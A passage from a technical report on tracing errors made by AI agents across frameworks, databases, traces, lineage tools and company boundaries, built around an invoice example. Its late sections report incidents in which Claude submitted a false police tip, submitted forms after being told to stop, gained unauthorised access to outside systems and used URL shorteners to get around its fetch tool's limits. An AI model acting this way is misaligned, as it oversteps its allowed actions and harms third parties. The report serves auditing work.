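All four frameworks answered every question correctly, so a test of the answers alone would not reveal that two frameworks kept too little for an investigator to reconstruct what the model had received. LangGraph and the OpenAI software both kept enough, but LangGraph used about 15 times as much space. The extra space may not all be wasted, because the frameworks' default settings support different ways of resuming a task.

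Storage grows fastest when a framework saves the full history at every step. In one test, an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times, and one such framework left 323 MB on disk. Yu and colleagues fitted storage to T^α, where T is the number of rounds. For the three frameworks that saved full histories, α was between 1.74 and 1.95, so doubling the length of a session more than tripled its storage.

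Most of the saved text is repeated. Yu and colleagues divided it into chunks, gave each chunk an identifier calculated from its content, and stored identical chunks only once. This reduced storage by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7 and left the conversation histories as recoverable as before. The program had to extract the text from LangGraph's database before looking for repeated chunks. Searching the raw files had found almost none, because the file format splits long texts across pages and mixes them with other data.

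Another option is to save less. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a structured record of an agent's plan, steps and verdict. For an invented ten-step investigation, it estimates that this record would take up 25 to 130 KB, compared with 560 KB for repeated copies of the agent's state. But if the record leaves out a tool result, a reader can't tell from it whether the agent misread that result.

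Yu and colleagues also examined a deployed system that prepares supply-chain quotes. Its median task left 715 KB of data, but one in ten left more than 81 MB. The system had accumulated about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 rounds of work. At that average, 10,000 rounds a day would add 560 GB, about 35,000 times the size of the nightly row-level links for a million invoices. How a company stores its agents' text therefore affects the storage bill much more than whether it records rows or tables.

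### Dependence explosion

More detail doesn't help if each step still appears to depend on everything before it. Computer security researchers found this problem in operating-system provenance, which logs each time a process (a running program) reads or writes a file, opens a network connection or starts another process. An ordinary log doesn't show which input led to which output, so each output must be treated as depending on all of the process's earlier inputs. This is called dependence explosion. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that the resulting graphs can have over a million links, while managers surveyed about security products wanted between 10 and 100.

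*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who keeps an email program and the Firefox browser open. In 29 minutes, the user views 14 emails and 11 websites. One email contains a link to a malicious page, from which the user downloads and runs a program that opens a back door. An administrator who later finds the program can trace it to Firefox, but Firefox had 225 network connections, and any of them could be the source. The time of the download doesn't identify the right one, because Firefox saves files through a queue, and the connection closest in time to the save was to Google.

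Lee and colleagues' system, BEEP, divides a long-running process into units. Most long-running programs have a loop that waits for an event, such as a click or an incoming request, and then handles it. Each pass through the loop is one unit. All 94 long-running programs that Lee and colleagues examined had such a loop.

BEEP first runs a program on typical tasks to find its event loops and the memory locations that units use to pass work to one another. It then modifies the program to log the start of each unit and each use of those locations. In the Firefox example, these logs connect the unit that loaded the malicious page with the unit that saved the file. When an administrator traces an attack, the trace follows only the units connected to the symptom.

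| Case | Graph from the ordinary log | Graph from BEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Backward from the malicious program | 51 processes, 15 files, 251 connections | 10 processes, 2 files, 6 connections |
| Forward from a break-in | 348 processes, 512 files | 4 processes, 1 file |

In the forward case, the attacker edited a file that lists a user's past commands. Every new command-line session reads this file when it starts, so tracing with the ordinary log marked each later session as affected, along with nearly everything the user did in it. BEEP separated the unit that read the file from the units that ran later commands.

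BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%, and their logs grew by 12.28% on average and by 37.1% for Firefox. In a 24-hour test, BEEP wrote about 100 MB of a 700 MB log. The trial runs that find the loops are 10 to 200 times slower than normal use, but they happen before deployment. A dependency that never occurs in those runs may be missing from later records.

*MPI* avoids trial runs by having developers mark in the program's source code what counts as a task, such as one browser tab. It reports cleaner graphs and lower overhead than BEEP. *HADES* (2024) uses an even larger unit, the logon session, and can follow it from one machine to another.

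### The right unit for an agent

An AI agent also runs in a loop, but its steps are less self-contained than BEEP's units because the model normally receives the whole conversation again at each step.

Suppose an agent handles 40 customers in a row, reading three documents and updating one invoice for each. One document contains a wrong amount. If each update counts as depending on every document that the unit allows, the record looks like this:

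| Unit | Links from documents to updates | Updates under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole session | 40 × 120 = 4,800 | 40 |
| Step, with one continuous context | 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,460 | 1 to 40 |
| One customer, with a fresh context each time | 40 × 3 = 120 | 1 |

If the agent keeps one continuous context, an error in the first customer's documents could have affected all 40 updates, and an error in the last customer's documents only one. Dividing the log into steps therefore removes about half the links. Starting a fresh context for each customer removes nearly all of them, so the customer is the natural unit for this agent.

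However, tracing by task works only if the model starts each task with a fresh context. If the software labels each customer as a new task but continues the same conversation, the model can carry an amount from one customer to the next, and tracing by task would miss it. Even with fresh contexts, the agent may pass information between tasks through notes or memories. The software then has to log each write and read of them, as BEEP does for shared memory.

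A notes file that the agent reads at the start of every task could cause the same trouble as the list of past commands in Lee and colleagues' example. One wrong entry would make every later task suspect, even tasks to which the entry seems irrelevant. Splitting the notes by customer and loading only the relevant part would keep most tasks out of the affected set.

Each tool call is still worth recording separately because it connects the agent's record to the database transaction. For agents that use tools, Wang and colleagues recommend also recording the source of each parameter. In the bad write, the invoice number might have come from the accountant's instruction and the amount from a PDF. If the PDF is wrong, the amount is suspect but the choice of invoice is not. Software can record these sources with certainty when it fills in the values itself, but when the model writes the values,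 the recorded sources are usually guesses.

Recording small units and grouping them later is safer than recording only large ones. BEEP can log nested loops, and users then choose how much detail the graph shows. An investigator could similarly start with a graph of an agent's tasks and expand only the suspicious ones, down to their tool calls, which would be impossible if the log contained only sessions.

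### Pruning the log

Even with good units, logs become large. Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013) note in *LogGC* that an operating system's audit log can grow by gigabytes a day. Their system removes records of operations with no lasting effect. For example, if a program creates a temporary file, reads it back and deletes it, there may be nothing left that depends on the file. According to *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay*, a dissertation on BEEP and LogGC, removing these records reduces logs by an order of magnitude without making investigations less accurate.

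Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* that pruning can remove records of data that left the system. That would be a serious loss in agents' logs. Suppose the second agent writes its notice to A in a temporary file, emails it and deletes the file. Nothing on the machine then depends on the file, so pruning could remove its records even though A has the email. A company that prunes its agents' logs should therefore treat messages and other outside effects as permanent results and keep the records of everything that led to them.

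Another approach is to remove only records that don't change the answer to a trace. If a process reads the same unchanged file a thousand times, the first read may be enough to establish the dependency. Hossain, Wang and colleagues reduced the number of log records by a factor of 4.6 to 19 with techniques that preserve dependencies (*Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, 2018). The log of an agent that checks an unchanged status file 200 times would shrink in the same way. The pruning program must compare the file's versions, because even one changed value would make the next read a new dependency.

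Many pruning methods run on a central server after the logs arrive, so the machines that produce the logs must still capture, store and send everything, as *FAuST* points out. FAuST instead prunes the logs on those machines as they come in. This saves more, but a record that a machine discards by mistake never reaches the server.

### How long to keep the record

Nobody can trace an error discovered after the relevant logs have expired. The software in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* deletes records after 14 days by default and keeps only 50, unless someone marks a record for keeping. An agent that handles 100 cases a day could exceed that limit within hours. If A notices the credit hold only when placing an order a month later, the record of the agent's decision may be gone.

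The shortest retention period along a path limits the whole trace. Suppose the agent's log lasts 14 days, the database's old row versions last 30, and the credit service's records last 90. After 14 days, an investigator can still find the transaction that changed i2, but not the prompt behind it. After 30 days, the trail ends at the total unless the database stored row-level links separately. Companies can plan retention periods by estimating how long errors usually stay hidden, for example until the next monthly statement or annual audit. They can also keep the links for years, since links are small, and delete the bulky prompts sooner.

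The law sets a minimum for some systems. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers (the companies that develop the systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them) to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

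An agent that only updates invoices probably isn't high-risk, but an AI system that assesses people's creditworthiness generally is. The Act requires a level of traceability suited to the system's purpose. It doesn't generally specify how detailed logs must be or require them to link events, so a company could keep its logs for six months and still be unable to trace an error through them. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

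Keeping more data for longer can conflict with privacy law. An agent's prompts may contain names, addresses and whole emails, including those of people who have nothing to do with the task. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it for their purposes, and people can in many cases demand its erasure. There are exceptions, including for data that an organisation must keep by law. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. A company therefore can't assume that a logging duty justifies keeping every prompt in full.

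Erasure is harder when a framework repeats the conversation in every saved prompt, because the company has to find all the copies. Storing each chunk of text only once makes this easier, but several people's records may share a chunk. If a program calculates a chunk's identifier from a short text such as a name, someone could recover the name by trying likely candidates. Random identifiers avoid this, though a link may still be personal data if it points to a known customer.

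Zhang suggests that the system should record each deletion, so that results which depended on the deleted data become "undecidable" instead of looking valid. Suppose A is a sole trader who successfully asks the company to erase an old email that the first agent read before changing i2. The company could delete the email's text from every prompt and keep a node with a random identifier, the deletion date and the link to tool call c83. Forward tracing from the call would still find the hold and the message to A. But if the correct amount appeared only in that email, nobody could still check whether the agent had misread it.

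## Where the trail breaks between platforms

The invoice error has passed through software run by different teams or companies, each with its own way of identifying records. Even if every log is still available, an investigator needs an identifier that both systems stored in order to follow the error from one to the next.

| Handover | Identifier that could connect the two sides | How it can disappear |
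|---|---|---|
| First agent to database | Tool call c83 | The tool doesn't save it with transaction T9 |
| Database to warehouse | Invoice number i2 and the row's version | The nightly job copies the number but not the version |
| Warehouse to credit service | Customer A and the date of the total | The service stores the hold but not the total behind it |
| Credit service to second agent | Hold h7 | The service overwrites the list each morning |
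| Second agent to document | Document number and revision | Somebody pastes the text into another document |
| Second agent to email | The message's own identifier | The mail tool returns only "sent" |

The path from the tool call to the email has five handovers. If each one kept its identifier 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole path would be traceable only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

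### Identifiers that travel with a request

Large websites have a similar problem because dozens of programs may help to answer one request. Distributed tracing gives the request an identifier, which each program passes to the next. The standard format comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021). Trace context means identifiers passed along with a request so that work in several services can be joined to it. In a web request, it looks like this:

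```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The 00 is the format's version. The long number after it is the trace-id, which stays the same in every service. The shorter number is the parent-id, which identifies the operation that made this call, so each service that records its own work replaces it before calling the next. The final 01 means the caller may have recorded its part. A companion field, `tracestate`, can hold tracing vendors' own identifiers.

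The open-source project OpenTelemetry provides software that creates these identifiers and passes them on. It records each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time and a link to the parent operation. Its conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the model, the agent and the tool call, so tools can read one another's records.

Agents often reach their tools through MCP. The current specification, described in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), reserves a place for trace context in each request's metadata. The bad write could therefore arrive at the invoice tool like this:

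```
"method": "tools/call",
"params": {
  "name": "update_invoice",
  "arguments": { "invoice_id": "i2", "amount": 7000 },
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01"
  }
}
```

The field is optional, and it helps only if the tool saves the trace-id with the database transaction, as with the tool call's identifier.

Earlier versions of MCP also had a session identifier, which could help an investigator group an agent's calls. The July 2026 version removed it so that any copy of a server can answer any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to connect several calls can issue its own identifier and have the model pass it back.

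A trace also shows less than a provenance graph, because its links show which operation called which, not which data an output came from.

Many traces are incomplete on purpose, because recording every request puts a heavy load on a busy system. W3C gives the example of keeping 1 trace in 100. At that rate, a bad write has a 99% chance of going untraced. If two companies sampled independently at that rate, both would record only 1 request in 10,000. The second company can use the last part of `traceparent` to follow the first company's choice, but it doesn't have to. For agents, it would be safer to record every call that changes data, whatever the sampling rate for the rest.

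### Requests end and data remain

Even a perfect trace of the bad write ends at about 16:02, when the tool reports success. The nightly job starts nine hours later on a schedule, not in response to the agent's request, so it gets a new trace-id or none. W3C defines a distributed trace as the events that result from "a single logical operation", and the update and the nightly job are two operations. An auditor could read the same invoice a year later, long after the tracing system had deleted its record of the update.

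Data lineage tools follow the data instead. OpenLineage is an open standard for reporting what data jobs read and write. When a job runs, it sends an event with the job's name, an identifier for this run, and the input and output datasets. For the nightly job, the main content might be:

```
run:      7f3c (completed)
inputs:   accounting.invoices
outputs:  warehouse.invoices, warehouse.customer_totals
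```

OpenLineage can also show which columns an output came from, but its standard events don't list rows, so every customer's total would look suspect from this event alone. The event doesn't identify the agent either, because the job only read a table and didn't interact with the agent that had changed it.

The two kinds of record can meet at the row version. If the invoice tool saves the trace-id in the `agent_calls` table, and the nightly job records which state of the invoices table it read, an investigator can follow these links:

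```
trace-id       -> T9             (agent_calls)
T9             -> i2 at 7,000    (history of updates)
i2 at 7,000    -> run 7f3c       (table state that the run read)
run 7f3c       -> A's total      (database provenance)
```

None of the standards creates the second and third links automatically. Somebody has to configure the database to keep its history and the job to record the state it read.

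The standards are also at different stages of development.

| Standard | What it identifies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trace Context Level 1 | One request across services | W3C Recommendation since February 2020, with editorial updates in November 2021 |
| Trace Context Level 2 | The same, with new rules for generating identifiers | Candidate Recommendation in August 2025 |
| Baggage | An application's own labels for a request | Candidate Recommendation in August 2025 |
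| OpenTelemetry | Operations within a trace | Core tracing specification stable since 2021; generative AI conventions still in development in late 2025 |
| OpenLineage | Job runs and datasets | Core schema at version 2-0-2 in 2025 |
| MCP | Tool calls and other requests | Version 2026-07-28 |

W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) gave the end of 2025 as the expected completion date for Level 2, but W3C doesn't appear to have promoted it since. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) lists 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version of MCP.

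### How often one company loses the context

According to the W3C charter, traces "are often broken". *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens at a large short-video platform and describes a system built to repair the breaks. The platform runs on thousands of microservices, small programs that call one another. In a snapshot from July 2025, 673 of 1,133 services (59.4%) had at least one break.

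A typical break happens at a queue. One part of a service puts a task on the queue, and a worker picks it up later. The task contains the data the worker needs but not the trace context. The worker therefore starts a new trace, and its next call appears to have no parent. The usual tests still pass because the user gets the right result.

Some work starts by itself, so a call without a parent isn't always a mistake. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 such calls from 73 services.

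| What they found | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No user request caused the call, or developers had detached it on purpose | 53.3% | 580 |
| Mismatch in lifecycle or configuration | 20.2% | 220 |
| The call continued a request but had lost its context | 15.6% | 170 |
| The caller was a sidecar (a helper program) without its own service identity | 10.8% | 118 |

The code that needs repair is also hard to find. In a sample of 123 broken calls, 91.1% were at least five levels down the chain of services, often far from the shared code that had to change. Engineers needed a median of 90 minutes to repair a break, not counting review and rollout.

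Backstitch uses a language-model coding agent for this work, inside a fixed procedure:

1. **Replay.** The system runs the unmodified service in a test environment, once idle and once with copies of real requests. If the suspicious call appears only with the requests, they probably caused it.
2. **Search.** The agent reads the source code backward from the call, through queues, callbacks and shared libraries, to the last point where the work still had its context.
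3. **Repair.** It makes a small change there, based on a collection of repairs that engineers have approved. If the evidence doesn't support any of them, it makes no change.
4. **Test.** The system replays the same requests. The call must still happen, now with its parent, and unrelated work must not have acquired the request's context.

The owners of the code then decide whether to accept the change. They reviewed 114 proposals and approved 96.

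| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 240 repaired calls in 16 services | 90.46% broken | 8.70% in the first week, 4.69% in days 7 to 30 |
| All monitored calls, without known exceptions | 20.12% broken | 8.55% after 112 days |
| The same, weighted by traffic | 6.90% broken | 1.87% after 112 days |

For the 240 calls, the rate fell from 79.92% on the day before deployment to 16.46% on the day of deployment, which is strong evidence that the repairs worked. But this doesn't show how often repairs succeed, because Dang and colleagues chose these calls from cases where the break had later disappeared. When the system worked without an engineer's supervision, 192 of the 280 deployed cases with a recorded result (68.6%) were successful. The fleet-wide improvement may also have other causes, including manual repairs and ordinary product changes.

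Repairing one break often made others visible further down the chain. In the part of the fleet that serves the main video feed, successive rounds revealed 586, 637, 414, 157, 51 and 37 services with newly visible breaks. An investigator who repairs one break in an agent's trail will therefore probably find more further along.

### Why copying the context everywhere is wrong

Dang and colleagues explain why making every program pass on whatever context it last received would create new errors. At each handover, a developer has to decide which requests, if any, the later work belongs to, and whether it may continue after the original request's deadline.

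The nightly batch job has several parents. A's total depends on i1 and i2, which different requests may have written weeks apart. If the job inherited the context of the last invoice it read, the trace would attribute every total to the request that wrote that invoice. A provenance graph avoids this because an activity can have any number of "used" links. OpenTelemetry similarly lets a span link to several others without making any of them its parent.

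A delayed retry should keep only part of the first attempt's context. Suppose the credit service fails to place a hold at 06:00 and tries again at 06:30. The retry should keep its link to the first attempt, or the hold will appear to have no origin. But if it also inherits the first attempt's deadline of 06:01, the software may cancel it immediately.

Repairs at this point can easily go wrong, as Dang and colleagues found when they tested a coding agent on a benchmark of 78 broken calls. Without the collection of approved repairs, the agent edited the right place every time, but at least 39 of its repairs were clearly wrong. With the collection, it matched the location of the human repair in 77 cases.

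Some of these problems matter less when the damage has already happened. Nothing is running any more, so an investigator can add missing links to the record without worrying about deadlines. But batches still need several parents, and a wrong link would still put correct data under suspicion.

### When another company runs the next system

The 59.4% is a share of services, not requests, and a service counts even if only one of its many calls is broken. The study measured request tracing at one company, not data lineage or AI agents, so it can't show how often context disappears between separate companies. Breaks might even be less common there, because companies usually connect through ordinary web requests, which standard tracing software handles well, while many of the breaks in the study were at queues and callbacks inside a service.

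Breaks between companies would be much harder to repair, though. Dang and colleagues could read the source code, replay real requests and deploy new versions, but a customer can't do any of this with a supplier's software. If a company with all this access had breaks in most of its services, it would be unwise to rely on an unbroken trace through several companies that lack such access to each other's software.

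Some breaks at company boundaries are deliberate, to protect privacy. A supplier can use an unchanged trace-id to connect requests that the customer may want to keep separate, so W3C allows services to start a new trace. The company can still follow the trail if it records the old and new identifiers together before sending the request. Trace context must not contain personal data, so the customer's name or the accountant's email address can't serve as the link.

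Suppose the credit service belongs to a vendor that returns holds but doesn't release its logs. The company can save every total it sends and every hold it receives, with the times and the vendor's request numbers. These records show that A's hold came back after the company sent A's total of 7,400, but not whether the vendor also used A's payment history or compared A with other customers. If it did compare them, the 7,000 could have affected B's rating as well, and only the vendor could find out. A company that depends on such a service could ask for a contract that gives it access to the relevant logs.

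Files are even easier to lose track of. Somebody might download the totals as a spreadsheet, rename the file and email it to a bank. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's content, still identifies the file after renaming, but changes if someone edits a cell or saves the file in another format. A column with the nightly job's run number in every row would survive both changes, unless someone deleted it or copied only the amounts. The company can record that it sent the file to the bank, but not who opened it there or used its numbers.

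### Which agent acted, and for whom

A complete trail between systems may still identify the wrong person. If the first agent uses the accountant's password or access key, other systems record the accountant as the author of its changes. If the accountant also edits i2 by hand that afternoon, the log lists two changes under the same user, with no sign that software made one of them.

MCP doesn't yet give servers a reliable way to tell which agent sent a request. A request can include the name and version of the client software, but the sender supplies them and the protocol doesn't verify them. They also identify only the product, so they can't distinguish between ten agents running the same accounting assistant. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) says that authorization is still built around a person approving access in a browser. It calls for servers to recognise agents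 by standard credentials instead of "pasted API keys and long-lived tokens", and lists agent identity and delegation as priorities for coming versions.

A published internet standard for exchanging access tokens, RFC 8693, already has a way to name both parties. A token for the bad write could contain:

```
"sub": "accountant",
"act": { "sub": "agent1" }
```

The first line identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the second identifies the agent. This corresponds to PROV's "actedOnBehalfOf" relation. Such a token helps only if the agent gets one and the receiving system records both names.

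Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a common format for the whole chain from a user's instruction to its effects. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It has four types of record:

| Record | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The accountant asks the agent to update the accounts |
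| Delegation | The agent lets a helper agent read the mailbox for half an hour |
| Authorization transition | The accountant approves changes to invoices, which the agent could previously only read |
| Action | The agent changes i2 |

Each record contains a shared trace identifier and a reference to an earlier event. An action record also identifies the agent and the person it acted for. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, so an investigator can compare what the agent reported with what the service received. The service might also get a receipt from an append-only log, which would make the record hard to deny or change later.

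The proposal would help trace the 7,000 back to the accountant's instruction. Forward tracing would still stop at the database, because the sample action record names the target system and the operation but not the resulting row version. The nightly job has its own trigger and would have a different trace identifier. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone involved colludes.

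Sharing the records creates a privacy problem because the trace identifiers can reveal the size of a company's workflow and who took part. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of participants with a random identifier when a request leaves the company, and keeping the record that links the two inside the company.

The proposal is an early one. The version from May 2026 is numbered 00, is an individual submission, and had an expiry date of 19 November 2026. The IETF allows anyone to submit such drafts, and they often change or lapse. Kuehlewind and Birkholz build on several others:

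| Draft | What it would provide | Version in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | A format for recording conversations with agents | 00, individual |
| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | A way to mark an actor as an AI agent | 00, individual |
| Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains | Proof of who delegated to whom | 00, individual |
| Transaction Tokens | User and request details that travel through a chain of services | 08, working group |
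| WIMSE architecture | Identities for running software | 07, working group |
| SCITT architecture | Append-only logs with receipts | 22, working group |

The working group drafts have had more review, but they deal with software in general. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a proposal from outside the IETF, comes closer to covering the data as well. Its "decision–action lineage" runs from the source data through the agent's decision and action to the effects, with an entry for each handover between agents. The term is the paper's own, not an established standard.

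### Matching records without a shared identifier

When no shared identifier exists, an investigator can compare the contents of the records. Suppose again that the company has a million invoices, 100 for each customer, and that a spreadsheet at the bank contains the amount 7,000. If 1 invoice in 2,000 has that amount, about 500 invoices match. If the spreadsheet also names customer A, the expected number of accidental matches among A's other invoices is about 0.05. If the spreadsheet instead contains the total of 7,400, matching by amount finds nothing, because no invoice has that amount.

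Timestamps alone usually leave many possible matches. If the database handles 20 updates a second, and clock differences and network delays leave a five-second uncertainty, 100 updates are candidates. The window is much wider for the nightly job, because any update since the previous night could have affected it.

Record keys such as i2 are usually the best evidence, but they identify an invoice, not its version. If a report also records when it read the data, the database's history can show which version it used. Keys can also mislead, for example when two subsidiaries both have an invoice i2, or when staff merge two customers' accounts and one number disappears.

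Requiring the key, amount and time to match removes most false links, but can also remove true ones. A record whose amount was converted to euros would not match, and neither would a copy that a delayed job made the next day. Partial matches are therefore worth keeping as candidates, as in *AgentTrails*.

The investigator also has to allow for records that have no match. Of the 1,088 calls that Dang and colleagues inspected, only about 170 were known to have lost a request's context. A program that gave every call the nearest plausible parent would have invented many links. Similarly, a program that looked only for the closest tool call could invent a link for a hold that a staff member placed by hand.

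Testing can reduce some of the uncertainty, as in Backstitch's replay. A company could enter an invoice with an unusual amount in a test copy of its systems, run the nightly job and the credit check, and see which records differ from those in a run without the invoice. This would show which routes an error can take, including some that nobody had documented. The investigator would then know where to look, though the test wouldn't prove that the agent's 7,000 took a particular route on the night in question.

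## Agents that act through shells, browsers and other open-ended tools

An agent's log is easiest to match against other systems when each tool call identifies what it changed. The invoice tool can change only invoices, and its arguments were i2 and 7,000. But many agents can also run almost any operating system command through a shell, use a browser, or write and run their own programs. The log of one of these actions may not show whether it changed one record, thousands or none.

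Suppose the company keeps its invoices in a text file, and the agent has misread the correct amount of i2. It runs this command:

```
sed -i 's/700/7000/' invoices.csv
```

The command replaces the first "700" on every line with "7000". It changes i2 as the agent intended, but it also turns an invoice for 1,700 into one for 17,000. If the agent repeats the command after a timeout, i2 becomes 70,000. The command prints nothing when it succeeds, so the tool-call log contains only the command and an empty result. If the operating system logs file access, its log would also show that a process called `sed` read the file and replaced it. To find out which lines changed, an investigator needs a copy of the file from before the command ran.

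An effect is declared if the tool's description or the call's arguments identify what the call will read or change. Most effects of open-ended tools are undeclared, and other records can reveal only some of them.

| Interface | Tool-call log | What other records can add | What may remain unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice tool | Invoice, amount, result | Transaction and row versions, from the database | Later uses of the row |
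| Shell command | Command, printed output | Programs started, files opened and connections made, from the operating system | Which part of a file changed, effects on other machines |
| Generated code | The code, if the agent saved it through a logged tool | The same as for a shell command, for each run | Which data the code used for which output |
| Browser click | Button or screen position, perhaps a screenshot | The site's address, from the network; the form's contents, from the software that controls the browser | What the site did with the form |

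The company must keep all these records where the agent can't alter them. Network records give the least detail because most traffic is encrypted. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of AI agents on company computers, adds that network traffic doesn't show which process opened a connection. Operating-system logs do show the process, but they are prone to dependence explosion, in which each output of a long-running process appears to depend on every input that came before it.

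Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose that every operation in an outside system should declare whether it is read-only, safe to repeat or reversible, and which operation reverses it. They describe MCP's tool annotations as an early step. However, an MCP annotation describes a whole tool, not a single call, so developers have to mark a shell tool as one that may destroy data, even if the agent only uses it to list files. Declarations are more informative when developers give the agent narrow tools for its common tasks and keep the shell for the rest.

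### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It wrote as a witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description in the area. In ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic says its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions".

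Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who hadn't known about it until then, found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable.

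Anthropic and the police website both had records of the tip during those weeks. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, while the police website had stored the submission. But in a log of browser actions, sending a murder tip can look much like sending a search query, since both are clicks on a button. Software that controls a browser could list every form the agent sends to an outside site, along with what the agent entered in each field. Many entries would be harmless, but a person or program reviewing the list that night would have had a good chance of noticing the tip.

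A model can also be wrong about what a click will do. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Claude submitted several of them because it expected another confirmation page, according to the company's explanation, quoted by Novaknown. An investigator who had only the model's stated plan would conclude that it had submitted nothing.

Tracing backward from the police records would have been even harder. Novaknown reports that the tip's name and contact fields were blank. The website may have stored the sender's network address, but the address alone wouldn't have identified the test run or the model.

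Finding an agent's outside effects in a company's own logs can take a lot of work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents but had overlooked some runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found no other case as severe.

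In all four incidents, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The transcripts were therefore wrong about where Claude's commands went. A separate log of outgoing connections would have shown that the commands were reaching real systems.

A web address in the log may not identify the site the agent reached. Anthropic found Claude using URL-shortening services, which replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. If the log contains only the short address and the service later deletes that address, the destination is lost unless the tool or the network recorded it.

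### A script that runs a week later

Sometimes the harmful write hasn't happened yet when the agent's session ends. Suppose the accountant asks the first agent to keep invoices in step with a file that a supplier updates every week. The agent writes a script and schedules it with cron, a standard scheduler on Linux. One line of the script removes the commas that separate thousands:

```
amount = int(text.replace(",", ""))
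```

A script strips commas from numbers, which correctly turns "1,200" into 1200. But the next file uses a comma as the decimal sign, so 700 appears as "700,0", and the script reads it as 7000.

| When | Event | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 16:05 | Agent writes the script | Agent's log, call c91 |
| Monday, 16:08 | Agent tests it on the current file, and all amounts are right | Agent's log, call c92 |
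| Monday, 16:10 | Agent schedules it for every Monday at 16:00 | Agent's log, call c93 |
| Next Monday, 16:00 | Cron runs the script, which sets i2 to 7,000 | Cron's log and the database |

The records of the bad write don't mention the agent. Cron starts the script under the accountant's account, no model is involved in the run, and any trace context from the agent's session is gone. The database's history contains an SQL command and the accountant's name. An investigator who searches the agent's log for a call that updated i2 won't find one.

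The script file connects the two Mondays. In PROV's notation, the links are:

```
wasGeneratedBy(script_v1, c91)
used(run1, script_v1)
used(run1, supplier_file_2)
wasGeneratedBy(i2_v2, run1)
```

To record the first two links, the agent's software can save a hash of each program the agent writes, and a wrapper around cron can save a hash of each program it runs. If the hashes match, the run used the agent's version. If a clerk edited the script during the week, the hashes differ, and someone needs the file's version history to tell which lines came from the agent. The wrapper should also pass the run's identifier to the database, as the invoice tool does with the tool call's identifier. This is safer than relying on the model to include the identifier in every script it writes.

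The result of a forward trace depends on when it is run. On the first Monday evening, the affected set of c91 contains the script, its test results and the schedule, but no wrong invoice. A week later it also contains the wrong invoice i2, and it can grow every Monday as long as the schedule exists. A forward trace should therefore list any program or schedule that is still active, as well as the data it has already changed.

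The script can also last longer than the record of the call that created it. If the supplier's file changes format after five weeks and the agent's log is kept for only 14 days, the record of call c91 will be deleted before the first wrong amount appears. A company could avoid this by keeping the record of any call that created a program for as long as the program exists or its outputs may need to be traced.

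Other changes can have delayed effects too. An agent might add an email forwarding rule or a database trigger, which is code that runs whenever someone changes a table. A trigger is especially confusing because the harmful write happens inside someone else's transaction.

### State footprints

Mraz and colleagues propose a common way to describe an agent's reads and writes, whatever tools it uses. A task's state footprint consists of its read set and write set, and each set can contain items from three places, called scopes. One scope belongs to the orchestrator, the program that assigns subtasks to several agents and tracks their progress.

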